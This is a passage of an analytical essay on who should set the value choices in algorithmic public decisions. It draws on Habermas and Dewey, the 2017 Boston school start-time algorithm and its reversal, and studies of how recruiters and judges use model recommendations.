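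That last reply is not quite enough. Ministers already answer for thousands of decisions they never see, and a legislature could make a minister answer for an algorithm's decisions in the same way, so that voters would have someone to remove. Engin and colleagues can respond that no minister could have foreseen a case that calls for fresh moral judgment. This is convincing for child protection but less so for automatic parking fines, which are also coercive.

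The non-delegable core requires much more than a human in the loop. According to Engin and colleagues, an unbroken chain of authority must connect the decision to the people it affects. If a data analyst chose the threshold for suspicion, the chain is broken before the file reaches the caseworker, and the caseworker cannot mend it. The people affected must also be able to understand, contest and shape the system together, which is different from each of them having a right to appeal. Engin and colleagues also worry about harm that accumulates over many individually defensible decisions, as when ten caseworkers each gave away one parent's training place. They want institutions that can detect such patterns and have the power to correct them.

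### Would a perfect prediction be enough?

If an AI system could predict exactly which threshold residents would choose after a weekend of discussion, someone who likes surveys might suggest that the office adopt that threshold. Everyone would get the result of deliberation without spending a weekend on it.

Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, consider this shortcut for choosing which questions scientists should study. They reject the shortcut even though they grant that an AI system might understand people's values perfectly. They argue that even if such a system could predict an election with certainty, announcing the winner would not replace the election, because the result gets its authority from the citizens who deliberate and vote.

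The election analogy supports the claim that even a correct prediction would not bind anyone. Heidari and Mohseni also say that values are not "fixed facts waiting to be discovered" and that people form them partly through deliberation. If that is right, there may be no existing fact for the prediction to match. Suppose residents would settle on a threshold of 60% if a claimant spoke first and 40% if an investigator did. Then there is no single answer to what they would decide until somebody chooses how to run the discussion.

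The American philosopher John Dewey defended a similar idea in *The Public and Its Problems* (1927), partly in answer to Walter Lippmann's doubts about public opinion. He compared citizens to people wearing shoes, who know where the shoe pinches even if the shoemaker knows best how to fix it. He also thought the discussion and persuasion before a vote mattered more than counting the votes. Elsewhere he argued that people revise their aims as they find out what achieving them would involve.

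Heidari and Mohseni cite the philosopher Philip Kitcher for the view that the people affected decide, by deliberating, which scientific questions are significant. Kitcher's *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001) supports this view less than the citation suggests. He imagines an ideal conversation in which people learn about one another's needs and adjust their preferences, but he does not require a society to hold it. Research only has to pursue the questions people would have chosen in that conversation, so a perfect prediction of their choices would do very well by his standard.

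The case against the shortcut therefore depends more on Habermas and Dewey. There is also a practical objection, since nobody could check the prediction without holding the discussion. A prediction also leaves claimants with nobody to argue with, so they can't make others listen and give their reasons, as they could in a discussion even if they lost. Heidari and Mohseni still welcome AI systems that gather preferences and propose options, as long as people set the standards, keep real authority to reject a proposal, and can give reasons for what they accept.

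### Is opacity the real problem?

Danaher's argument relies heavily on people's inability to understand algorithmic decisions. Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, argues that this is an oversimplification. Opacity can make a government illegitimate, but only because it leads to violations of the public's rights or of obligations towards the public. Algorithmic decision-makers do not seem to be bound by those rights and obligations in the way human rulers are. Volkov concludes that the usual standards of legitimacy apply to them with less force, so critics of algocracy need new grounds for their objections.

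This has more force against an imagined government run by algorithms than against a benefits office. The department that runs the office has the obligations, and it cannot shed them by buying a model that nobody understands. Seth Lazar argues, in a paper summarised in MINT Lab's *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation*, that people generally must be able to know about the power that governs them and challenge it if need be. A claimant who cannot find out why the department stopped a payment can hardly contest the decision, and this is the kind of violation that Volkov's own account requires.

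*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) goes further and treats opacity as a defect in itself. It defines power as legitimate when the people subject to it can recognise it as rightfully exercised. They can do this only if officials can connect a decision to facts and rules in terms they understand. Under this definition, opacity matters even when it violates no other right, so the disagreement with Volkov is partly about what legitimacy means.

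Defenders of deliberation do not have to win this dispute, because even a fully transparent model can lack the people's authorization. Suppose the office published every detail of its model, including a threshold of 25% that an analyst had picked. The residents still would not have chosen the threshold. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Algorithms and the justification of power*, Lazar holds that ultimate authority must rest with the people collectively, and that others have proper authority only if the people have granted it.

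### Majorities and minorities

A majority can also use public control against minorities. Masley imagines a town that is 80% Catholic and 10% Muslim, where residents vote on everything anyone wants to build. The Muslims want to buy land for a mosque, but most voters think it would belong to a false religion that sends people to hell, so it probably never gets built. Masley contrasts a "pluralist" democracy, in which people with very different beliefs share control without forcing one way of life on everybody, with a "homogenizing" one, which looks for the values of the good majority and pushes everyone else to conform to them.

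The claimants in the survey example lost to a majority too. Discussion might have helped them, because the other residents would have had to offer reasons that a claimant could be expected to accept, and "better you than me" is not one. But people can listen politely and then vote as they had planned. Deliberation alone therefore does not protect minorities enough. They also need rights that no majority can vote away, and Green's red lines would serve the same purpose.

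This concession doesn't help the case for relying on a reviewer, because a caseworker may share the majority's prejudices and would apply them in private. Masley objects when people extend deliberation too far into everyday life, but he considers it a great model for specific government decisions. The threshold for investigating a benefits claim is clearly one of those.

Some people who call for democratic control may also dislike what they get. Masley quotes DeepMind's co-founder Mustafa Suleyman on an outside ethics board that Google set up. One of its nine members was a prominent conservative. Campaigners demanded her removal, other members resigned, and the board collapsed within about a week. If the public decides how suspicious a benefits office should be, people who think claimants are cheats will have a say too.

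### When a fair process gives a bad answer

In *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) argue that a legitimate process does not guarantee good norms, since majorities have often endorsed discrimination. They cite a survey in which fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon said that taking a bribe at work is never justifiable. A benefits office that followed such opinions might let its caseworkers favour people who bribe them. Kazeev and Phan would require AI systems to meet minimum standards of competence, accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, whatever the public prefers.

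Defenders of deliberation can accept this distinction, which Estlund also draws, because they claim only that the public is entitled to choose the threshold. Even with a floor, someone would still have to choose, because thresholds of 25% and 80% can both be accurate, honest and lawful. Kazeev and Phan themselves recognise a wide range of legitimate trade-offs where no outside benchmark shows which side is correct, and they want the floor to be public and open to challenge from affected communities.

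Still, accepting the distinction has a drawback. If residents choose a harsh threshold after a proper debate, a caseworker who respects their decision will sometimes open an investigation that goes against the caseworker's own conscience. A defender of deliberation has to say that the caseworker should usually open it anyway, as long as it respects the claimant's rights, and then argue for a kinder threshold at the next debate. Someone who cares most about the claimant will want the caseworker to stay free to refuse.

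### Which decisions deserve a debate

The public could not deliberate about each of the thousands of ways American federal agencies use AI. Heidari and Mohseni accept that full deliberation is demanding and would reserve it for sufficiently important decisions, as legislatures do. Green's procedure likewise applies only when the stakes are high, and the non-delegable core offers some criteria for judging the stakes. But deliberating about the "high-impact" uses alone would still take a lot of time, and someone has to decide what counts as important. An agency could also avoid deliberation on a choice by treating it as technical, which Caputo calls values laundering.

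A more practical plan is to debate general rules. Residents might decide once how many innocent people any benefits model may trouble for each error it finds, then leave engineers to build models that stay within that limit. This works only if residents can settle the goal before seeing what the models can do, and engineers can pursue it without making further value judgments.

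## Can goals be separated from optimisation? The Boston school timetable

Debating a rule once and leaving engineers to carry it out is an old model of how politicians and experts can work together. Habermas compared it with two rival models in his 1960s essay *The Scientization of Politics and Public Opinion*.

In what Habermas called the decisionistic model, the politician decides the ends and the expert finds the means. He traced this model to the sociologist Max Weber, who thought that reason cannot settle conflicts between ultimate values. Somebody therefore has to decide, and the public can vote that person in or out but has little part in the decision itself. In the technocratic model, the expert in effect decides everything, because once specialists can calculate the best policy, the politician can only adopt it. Habermas objected that the calculation does not remove questions about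 how people should live, and that the expert answers them without saying so.

Habermas preferred a pragmatistic model, taken from Dewey, in which ends and means change each other. People learn that a goal requires more sacrifice than they thought and give it up, or a new technique makes them want something that had never seemed possible. Politicians and experts have to revise ends and means together, and in public, because the values at stake are the public's. He thought that only this model necessarily involves democracy, though he doubted that modern societies had the public life it needs.

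A rule that residents fix and engineers apply comes closest to the decisionistic model, except that the residents take the politician's place.

### How much evidence is enough?

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that experts cannot avoid making value choices of their own. Evidence never conclusively proves a hypothesis, so a scientist must decide when it is strong enough to accept one. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People want far more certainty that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis *inductive risk*. The benefits office faces this risk when it decides whether to investigate all files above 25% or only those above 80%.

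Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists need not accept any hypothesis, because they can report a probability and let someone else decide what to do about it. This would preserve the division of labour, since the data team would report that a file has a 30% chance of error and the minister would decide how much risk is acceptable. Rudner had anticipated this reply, arguing that anyone who reports 30% has accepted that the evidence for that figure is good enough. Heather Douglas later pointed out that similar judgments come much earlier in research, for example when a pathologist classifies a borderline slide of rat liver as cancerous or not.

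The argument proves that technical work involves value choices throughout, but not that all of them are important. Many make no practical difference, and a minister could set a policy for the ones that do. How well goals can be separated from optimisation is therefore partly an empirical question. Boston tried to separate them twice in one year, with the same engineers.

### Fifty fewer buses

Boston Public Schools spent more on transport per student than any other district in the United States, and ten employees took thousands of hours to draw its bus routes by hand. In 2017 the district held a contest for a better method, which a team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) won. *From School Buses to Start Times* (Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin, 2019) explains how the team's algorithm works.

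It first assigns students to stops near their homes. It then joins the stops into trips for each school and makes several versions, some with fewer buses and some with shorter rides. Finally, it picks one version for each school so that as many buses as possible can drop off one group of children and go straight to collect another. The cheapest version for one school may be bad for the city, because a bus on a long route may finish too late to serve a second school. In tests on invented districts, choosing between two versions per school instead of using one improved the results by 20%.

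The hand-drawn routes needed 650 buses and the algorithm's needed 530, a reduction that would have saved an estimated $10 million to $15 million a year. The district cut only 50 buses in the first year, to make the transition smooth, and saved about $5 million. The average ride stayed at around 23 minutes. According to Route Fifty's *How One City Saved $5 Million by Routing School Buses*, the human routers kept their jobs and still adjust the computer's routes by hand.

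The separation worked here, mainly because hardly anyone objects to fewer buses when children walk and ride no further than before. The team still had to make value choices. Unloading a bus may take only three minutes, but the team set the algorithm to have buses arrive 10 or 15 minutes before school so that fewer children would be late in bad traffic. A bigger buffer presumably requires more buses, so choosing its size is a small case of inductive risk, which an engineer could settle without upsetting anyone.

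The district made a larger decision when it removed 50 buses instead of 120, giving up half or more of the possible savings to avoid a sudden change. *AI bus route fail* (2023) discusses another school system, which let a company's AI cut its routes from 730 to 600 in one go, about the same proportion that Boston had declined to cut at once. Reports called the result a "transportation disaster". The cases differ too much for a proper comparison, but Boston's caution looks sensible. The algorithm was minimising buses, and the caution came from officials who cared about disruption.

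### The timetable as an optimisation problem

A bus can serve up to three schools in a morning only if they start at different times, so the timetable largely determines how many buses a city needs. The MIT team could cut the number to 450 by changing the start times as well as the routes.

The old timetable had other faults. In 1990 the city had divided its schools into groups starting at 7:30, 8:30 and 9:30 and promised to rotate the groups every five years, but it never did. By 2017, 74% of high school students started before 8 a.m., although the American Academy of Pediatrics recommends 8:30 or later for teenagers. By then, 33% of elementary students also finished after 4 p.m., when it is dark in winter. Elementary schools tended to start later in richer neighbourhoods.

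Bertsimas and colleagues treat the choice of a timetable as a problem with several objectives. In simplified form, the computer looks for the timetable $T$ that solves

$$\min_{T} \; \sum_{\alpha} \eta_\alpha\, C_\alpha(T)$$

where $C_\alpha(T)$ measures how badly the timetable does on objective $\alpha$, such as early starts for teenagers, and $\eta_\alpha$ is that objective's weight. Bus costs are the hardest to include, because whether one bus can serve two schools depends on both schools' times. The team therefore gives every pair of schools a score for how well their trips fit together at each combination of times. There are far too many timetables to try them all. The program starts with one, finds better times for a few schools while the rest stay fixed, and repeats this until it can make no further improvement.

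The school district chooses the objectives and the weights. One objective the team explored with Boston was limiting change, which adds a penalty whenever a school moves from its current time. The penalty can grow with the size of the move. In theory, this arrangement is ideal for separating goals from optimisation, because officials can express almost any priority as a number and leave the computer to find a timetable.

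### What the district asked, and what it did with the answers

The district began consulting in the autumn of 2016. It asked parents and staff to rate every start time from 7:00 to 9:30, at 15-minute intervals, on a scale from 1 to 7. Boston Public Schools' *Adjusting School Start Times* (2017), a presentation to the School Committee, reports answers from 6,365 parents and 2,102 staff, 1,660 comments through an online form, and meetings with more than 400 students and residents. The presentation also gives a total of about 20,000 people engaged, but roughly half of that total is website views.

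Times between 8:00 and 8:30 were the most popular, but there was no consensus, even within schools. At one large elementary school, every start time had at least one supporter and one opponent among the 76 parents who answered. The MIT team also plotted satisfaction against cost and found that a slight improvement in satisfaction could take dozens of extra buses and tens of millions of dollars.

Because of that curve, the officials decided that maximising average satisfaction made little sense. They replaced that goal with broader aims from the consultation: later starts for high schools, earlier finishes for elementary schools, priority for schools with many special education students, and savings to spend in classrooms, all pursued equitably. The team then explored tens of thousands of trade-offs, and officials compared timetables and picked one.

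Boston's officials replaced their goal after seeing its consequences, as Habermas recommends, but they did so without the public. Families had said which start times they liked, but they didn't see a timetable until officials had finished revising it. A survey about start times also can't measure how much people mind a change of start time. A parent who gives 7:15 a low score may mildly prefer another time or may be about to lose a job over it.

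Some technical details of the survey affected how much each group's opinions counted. The district chose to count parents' answers twice as much as staff's. Schools with more disadvantaged students had lower response rates. To keep a few answers from determining a whole school's result, the team added three imaginary parents with average opinions to every school's responses. This is a reasonable statistical fix, but it moved the results for the schools with the fewest responses towards the opinions of families elsewhere.

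### A vote on the criteria

On December 6, 2017, the School Committee unanimously approved the new policy. Mayor Marty Walsh had appointed all of the committee's seven members. According to the Boston Municipal Research Bureau's *Mayor to Appoint Two School Committee Members* (2017), a 13-member nominating panel, including four mayoral appointees, proposes three to five candidates for each seat, and the mayor chooses one. The committee's authority therefore came from voters only indirectly, through the mayor, and parents who disliked its decisions could vote against Walsh but not against its members.

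The committee approved criteria that every future timetable must optimise. NBC Boston reported that 105 of the district's 125 schools would have new times and that the district would announce the schedules the following day. WHDH's *Boston Public Schools talks with families about changing start time* reported that, before the vote, officials had not specified which schools the change would affect.

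The list came out on the Thursday night and did very well on the measures the district had chosen. The share of high school students starting before 8 a.m. would fall from 74% to 6%, and the share of elementary students finishing after 4 p.m. from 33% to 15%. But WBUR's *After BPS Reschedules School Start Times By Computer, Parents Push Back* (2017) reported that 17 schools, mostly for younger children, would open at least two hours earlier, and five at least two hours later. In *BPS Parent*, Karp, the father of a disabled three-year-old, wrote that the number of elementary schools starting at 7:15 would rise from six to 29. At one school in Roxbury, the day would end at 1:55 instead of 4:10, and a lawyer whose five-year-old went there calculated that the boy might have to spend 11 hours a day at school.

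### Sixteen days in December

A petition against the changes had more than 4,500 signatures by the Sunday and eventually nearly 9,000. On December 13, more than 80 people signed up to speak at the School Committee's meeting, some with signs reading "Families over algorithms". According to WGBH's *Parents demand district ditch early classes for elementary students* (2017), one mother told the members, "you asked us what we wanted. And you went ahead with what you wanted."

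Five city councillors asked the district to reconsider. One of them, council president Michelle Wu, said no school's start time should move by more than an hour from one year to the next and promised to vote against the school budget if the plan went ahead. *5 questions about Boston’s plan to change school start times, answered* (2017) reports that Superintendent Tommy Chang then paused the plan and invited families to ten public meetings in four days.

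On December 22, sixteen days after the vote, Chang withdrew the timetable, though the new bus routes stayed. The letter announcing this, which the Dorchester Reporter printed in full in *BPS will not implement new bell times after community rebuke*, said that the new times would have supported students' learning but "caused a more significant disruption to family schedules than we intended". The Boston Teachers Union welcomed the decision but added that the news would be hard for schools that started at 9:30 and for families who had been happy about later high school start times. Chang left the job six months later.

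### The case that the plan was fair

Both sides said they were defending equity. Chang told the parents on December 13 that the existing timetable favoured white children. Only 10% of white elementary students started before 8 a.m., compared with 31% of Black and 27% of Latino students. Under the plan, just under half of every group would start before 8.

The figures for students of all ages look better still. The legal scholar Ellen Goodman reports in The Regulatory Review's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* that about 54% of students in each major racial group would have started between 8 and 9 a.m., the slot most families wanted. Under the old timetable, the highest share was 39%, among white students. Disadvantaged teenagers stood to gain a lot, because they were more likely than others to start before 7:30 and research suggests that early starts do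 them more harm.

### The case that it was unfair

The Boston branch of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, opposed the plan together with two other groups. Lawyers for Civil Rights' *Joint Statement on Boston Public Schools’ Proposed Bell Times* supports later start times for high schools but points out that more than two thirds of Black and Latino elementary students, and almost 80% of Asian students, would start before 8 or after 9. It argues that sharing bad times equally between racial groups would still burden parents of colour more, because they are more likely to have low-wage jobs with fixed hours and less able to pay for childcare when school ends at 1:15. In West Roxbury, after-school care for two children cost over $700 a month, about a third of the income of a family of four at the poverty line.

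The two sets of figures do not conflict, because one covers all students and the other only young ones. Teenagers gained, while small children were worse off. Among elementary students, the plan achieved equality by giving early starts to more children in every group, so Black six-year-olds would have caught up with white ones, but more of them would have had to get up in the dark. One could call this progress because it narrows the gap between groups, or a step backwards because it makes life harder for the worst-off children. Goodman lists further meanings of equity in The Regulatory Review's *Defining Equity in Algorithmic Change*. A city might share out the unpopular times equally, share out the disruption equally, or give each family a time according to need. The district's goal was "equitable" start times, which could mean any of these.

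The plan also involved inductive risk. Chang had first defended it by citing "an abundance of research" that students do better when secondary schools start later and elementary schools start earlier. At the December 13 meeting, Chang and committee members acknowledged that there was little research on how such early starts affect young children. The evidence about teenagers was strong, but for six-year-olds the district was in effect accepting, on little evidence, the hypothesis that a 7:15 start does no serious harm. Whether that evidence was enough depends on how bad it would be to be wrong about thousands of children, which no one could determine from the sleep research.

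### What happens when a concern has no weight

An invented example shows how much can hang on a single number. A city is comparing two timetables. It measures the yearly cost of buses in millions of dollars, and counts in hundreds both the teenagers who start early and the young children whose start moves by two hours or more. The lower score wins:

$$\text{Score} = \text{cost} + a \times \text{teenagers starting early} + b \times \text{children moved by two hours or more}$$

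Plan A is (100, 20, 1) and plan B is (98, 5, 9). Plan B costs $2 million less and spares 1,500 teenagers an early start, but it moves 800 more young children. With $a = 1$, plan A scores $120 + b$ and plan B scores $103 + 9b$.

| Weight $b$ on moving young children | Plan A | Plan B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 103 | B |
| 1 | 121 | 112 | B |
| 2 | 122 | 121 | B |
| 3 | 123 | 130 | A |

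The two plans tie when $8b = 17$, so Plan B is better when $b$ is below 2.125. Setting $a = 1$ means the city would pay $10,000 a year to spare one teenager an early start, so Plan B is right for this city unless sparing a young child a two-hour move is worth more than $21,250 a year.

A city that leaves the move out of its formula sets $b = 0$, which is not a neutral choice, because B then wins however many children have to move. The right value of $b$ also depends on the other weight, $a$. If the city doubles $a$ to 2, the tipping point rises from 2.125 to 4, so officials need to choose the two weights together.

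A cap of the kind Wu proposed works differently. Suppose there is also a plan C, at (110, 14, 0), which moves no young child by two hours. It scores 124 when $a = 1$, so it wins only if $b$ is above 4. A rule that no child may move by two hours would select plan C whatever the weights. The city would pay $10 million more than under plan A, partly offset by the benefit of fewer teenagers starting early. That might be well worth it, but people seldom know how much a cap will cost when they demand one, or whose mornings will get worse when they demand savings.

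Hardly anyone could say in advance what $b$ should be, but most parents could look at plans A and B, with their own child's school in each, and say at once which they preferred. This is a strong argument for Habermas's third model. However, a parent who has seen the list knows how the plan affects one child and may stop caring about anyone else's. Ito, in *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI*, compares this with a study in which people approved of driverless cars that would sacrifice a passenger to save many pedestrians but would never buy one. People give fairer answers before they know where they will end up, though better-informed ones afterwards. A city probably has to ask at both stages, and Boston asked people who had seen the plan only after its committee had voted.

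### Was the consultation at fault?

Goodman argues that the plan failed because the district asked people what they wanted from school buses and start times in the abstract, but gave them almost no contact with the model, no clear account of its trade-offs and no chance to adjust it. The contest had been purely technical, so nobody had a reason to build a tool that would let families try out other timetables. In 2018, after the plan had been abandoned, the Boston Globe published a tool that let readers change how much weight it gave to cost, parents' preferences and student health.

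The council that represents parents of special education students learned of the policy two days before the announcement, according to Karp, although those students were supposed to be a priority. Ito believes that people who understood the timetable's purpose would have agreed that it was better overall than the old one, and suggests that a representative group of residents could have debated the priorities over several days.

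Ito's belief is harder to accept. Many protesters acknowledged that later starts were good for teenagers, but objected to what their own children would have to do in exchange. Goodman concedes that too many families may have found the change unacceptable however well it was explained. Better consultation would have helped far more by changing the plan than by persuading families to accept it.

### Was the formula at fault?

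A second explanation is that the objective function left out something people cared about. The MIT team could have avoided this, since limiting change was on its list of objectives. Ito notes that the team could also have added constraints to rule out extreme cases such as a 1:30 finish.

Administrators had considered $b$, however, and set it at or near zero. Goodman found that they had told the School Committee that they had chosen their goals over others, including "minimizing overall change in the system". Yet Chang wrote in the letter that the disruption was greater than the district intended. This suggests that officials rejected stability when it was a phrase on a slide, and understood the consequences only when they or the parents saw the list. Earlier that year the district had forgone millions of dollars to phase in a much smaller change to its buses.

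This reading fits the facts best. As Bertsimas and colleagues say, the team can model the families' "legitimate concerns" as further objectives within the same framework, but somebody still has to decide how much of one objective to give up for another. Goodman points out that more stability would have meant less equity, since an unfair timetable cannot become fair if nobody's times change. Boston had the software to rerun the timetable with any weights it liked, but Route Fifty reported in 2019, the routing algorithm's third year, that sweeping changes had still not happened.

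### Or did well-organised parents veto it?

Ito at first sided with the protesters and signed a newspaper article criticising the city. He changed his mind after the MIT researchers showed him a photograph of the protest in which nearly everyone was white, although only about 15% of families in Boston's public schools are white. The researchers had also noticed that most critics at the meeting came from wealthier parts of the city. On this reading, families with good start times and free evenings blocked a reform that would have helped everybody else, who stayed at home because they had nothing to complain about.

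This is surely partly true. People who lose something definite complain more loudly than people who gain something, and teenagers' health had no petition of comparable size. But a photograph of one meeting is weak evidence about a whole city. The NAACP is very unlikely to have been protecting white privilege. Dorchester Reporter's *At BPS bell time meetings, pleas for compassion and incorporating feedback* describes later public meetings, which each drew about 100 people. Those who came included a single mother who would have to wake her five-year-old at 5 a.m. and pay for care until 6 p.m., and teachers in Mattapan who objected to their school moving from 7:30 to 9:30. The plan also did not always hurt comfortable neighbourhoods. In West Roxbury, parents at one elementary school were angry because their 9:30 start would not change, while two other schools there kept their 8:30 starts. Michael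 Loconto, a committee member who defended the plan, had three daughters at those two schools, according to Dorchester Reporter (2018).

Nobody seems to have surveyed families about the finished timetable, so the balance of opinion is unknown. The veto reading may explain why the loudest objections came first, and it is a fair reason not to assume that the people who turn up represent the public. But it doesn't explain why groups that speak for poorer families also objected.

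Parents who felt that the committee had ignored them began asking for an elected one. Education Next's *Not So Apolitical, After All* reports that the City Council held a hearing on the idea in December 2018. The mayor still appoints the members. Michelle Wu, the mayor in December 2026, told the council that she would not support an elected committee, according to *Wu tells Council she’ll block bid for home rule* (Daniel, 2026). An elected committee might have approved the same criteria, since they sounded unobjectionable. Walsh, who was elected, backed down quickly once the consequences were public, and districts that gave families longer to see and discuss a new timetable have managed to change theirs.

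### Why nobody could fix one school

Boston's timetable had humans in the loop throughout. District officials chose the objectives, compared the computer's proposals and approved the result. The plan still moved the start of the day from 8:30 to 7:15 at the Henderson, a school in Dorchester where disabled and non-disabled children learn together, and a parent there wondered about "the human aspect of the algorithm". The school's families had overwhelmingly asked for a start between 8:00 and 8:30. About 42% of its 852 students have special needs, and the district had promised to make exceptions for schools with many medically fragile children.

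The officials' explanation suggests that this may not have been a mistake, though it looks like one a careful reviewer should catch. They told parents that early buses were more reliable, so an earlier start would suit children with special needs. Many of the school's parents thought the opposite. One father told WBUR that his family already needed almost two hours to get his disabled daughter out of the house. Everyone agreed that these children should come first, but that did not settle whether the school should open early or late.

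A caseworker in the benefits office can close one file without touching the others, but the Henderson's buses went on to other Boston schools. The district warned that changing one school's time would alter other schools' routes or greatly increase costs. It offered unhappy families after-school programmes, letters to their employers and transfers but, as WBUR noted, it did not offer to go back to the computer and adjust a single school. An official who sided with the Henderson parents would have had to find another school to take the 7:15 start, find the money for more buses, or ask for a new timetable with different weights. Each of these is a decision about the goals of the whole city's timetable, and a reviewer's authority to override one recommendation does not include the authority to make that decision.

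## Do reviewers act on their own values? The experimental evidence

A judge, recruiter or caseworker can usually change one decision at a time, unlike an official with a school timetable. If reviewers bring human values into automated decisions anywhere, they should do it in these jobs. Researchers have studied whether recruiters, bank staff, law students and working judges do this.

### When a second look reduces errors

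Suppose 10% of a system's recommendations are wrong, and a reviewer corrects 30% of the wrong ones but also overrides 5% of the correct ones. Out of 1,000 recommendations, 100 are wrong. The reviewer fixes 30 of these, leaving 70 errors, and adds 45 more by overriding some of the 900 correct recommendations. The total is now 115 errors, so review has raised the error rate from 10% to 11.5%.

In general, let $e$ be the share of recommendations that are wrong, $c$ the share of those that the reviewer corrects, and $s$ the share of sound ones that the reviewer spoils. The error rate after review is

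$$e(1-c) + (1-e)s$$

and this is lower than $e$ only if

$$\frac{c}{s} > \frac{1-e}{e}$$

When 10% of recommendations are wrong, a reviewer must be more than nine times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a sound one to reduce errors. This reviewer is only six times as likely, so the review adds errors. If 20% of recommendations were wrong, the ratio would only have to exceed four, and the same reviewer would cut errors from 20% to 18%. A caseworker who reduced errors with an office's first model may therefore increase them after the office buys a more accurate one, even while working in the same way.

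How often a reviewer disagrees is a poor guide to how much good they do. Here are three more reviewers of the same 1,000 recommendations:

| Reviewer | Wrong recommendations corrected | Sound recommendations spoiled | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rarely disagrees | 10% | 1% | 99 |
| Often disagrees | 50% | 20% | 230 |
| Disagrees selectively | 60% | 2% | 58 |

The first reviewer may have automation bias. This person does almost no damage but leaves the system's decisions nearly unchanged. The second reviewer catches five times as many mistakes as the first but more than doubles the total number of mistakes.

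### Recruiters and lenders with a biased adviser

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination, as the EU's AI Act assumes it can (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). They first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to play job and loan applicants. The applicants added sets of four numbers for five minutes to show how well they would work. They also received a loan of 100 units of play money, which grew to 300, and chose how much to return, as a measure of how reliably they would repay.

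The team then trained two kinds of AI model to predict how applicants had done. The "generic" models used age, education, income, an interview score, gender and nationality. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality, which lowered their accuracy from just over 91% to just under 85%. The generic models strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

Next, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each made 12 choices between two applicants. 460 worked alone, 474 had a fair model and 477 had a generic one. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had performed. Those with a model saw its grade for each applicant and which characteristics had raised or lowered that grade. The researchers also told them whether their model took account of gender and nationality, and warned users of the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

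Participants followed the two kinds of model equally often, so the warning seems to have made no difference. Even when a model's output clearly favored one applicant, participants chose that person only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most of them would have earned more by always following the model.

Yet this weak influence was enough to change whom the professionals favoured. Those working alone preferred women to men with similar characteristics. Those using the fair model showed no such preference, and those using the generic model preferred men. The fair model did not reduce bias by nationality, and users of the generic model discriminated against Italians.

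Participants also acted on their own preferences. Before making any choices, they told the researchers what kind of applicant they favoured, and both Germans and Italians tended to prefer their compatriots. These preferences predicted their choices about equally well whether they had advice from a fair model, advice from a biased one or no advice. People therefore kept acting on their own preferences when a model advised them, but those preferences included favouring compatriots, which legislators are unlikely to want to preserve when they require human oversight.

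Thirteen of the professionals later took part in interviews and workshops. They distinguished their own biases from those of their employer and of society, but saw their job as representing the employer. When the company's interests conflicted with their own idea of fairness, they put the company first, and they showed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override. Thirteen volunteers are too few to represent a profession, but when a company both buys a hiring model and pays the recruiter who checks it, the model and the recruiter may serve the same goal.

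The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough. It recommended that organisations monitor the results of AI-assisted decisions and give decision-makers data on their own possible biases.

### What judges do with a risk score

Judges have more independence than recruiters, and American courts have used risk scores long enough for researchers to study real cases. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a court official decides soon after an arrest whether to release the person on a signature or require cash bail. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the county showed the official a risk assessment in a randomly chosen half of these hearings. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) reports that this was, as far as its authors know, the first real-world randomised trial of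 how such scores affect judges.

The tool scores people on their age, charges and criminal record, and a formula turns the scores into a recommendation. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 of the cases. The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 75.5% of cases when the judge saw it and 69.9% when the judge did not. This suggests that little of the agreement was deference, as the advice changed, on balance, only about one decision in 18.

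The tool did not make the judge's decisions measurably more accurate. Following the tool alone would have led to worse decisions than the judge's, mainly because more people who would have stayed out of trouble without cash bail would have had to post it.

The final results were similar. Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) reported them to the county in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*. The tool had a larger effect on some groups. Among people with the second-highest score for risk of new crime, showing the score reduced releases on a signature from 58% to 45%. But 28% of all defendants whose scores were shown committed a new offence, compared with 27% of the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not change significantly either.

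Griffin and colleagues suggest two reasons. The scores were poor at separating risky people from safe ones in Dane County, and bail seems to have changed the behaviour of only about 5% of those arrested. If so, even a perfect reviewer could have done little to reduce crime by choosing differently between a signature bond and cash bail. The trial is good evidence that judges did not simply obey the tool, but it doesn't show much about how well they reviewed it.

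In the early 2000s, Virginia added risk scores to its sentencing guidelines for nonviolent felonies, so that a low score led to a recommendation against prison or jail. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges followed this recommendation in only 44% of cases, but that it still affected sentencing. Defendants who just qualified for it were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up than those who just missed it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The study found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

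A second tool, used for sex offenders, allowed judges to give longer sentences than the guidelines normally recommended when the score was high, but did not recommend shorter ones when it was low. Yet after Virginia introduced it, sentences for rape fell by about 24%. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that low scores gave judges political cover, since judges risk a public scandal when they release someone dangerous but usually not when they imprison someone harmless. Several judges told them this. If this explanation is correct, the score freed judges to impose the sentences they already thought right, although the state's sentencing commission had wanted longer ones.

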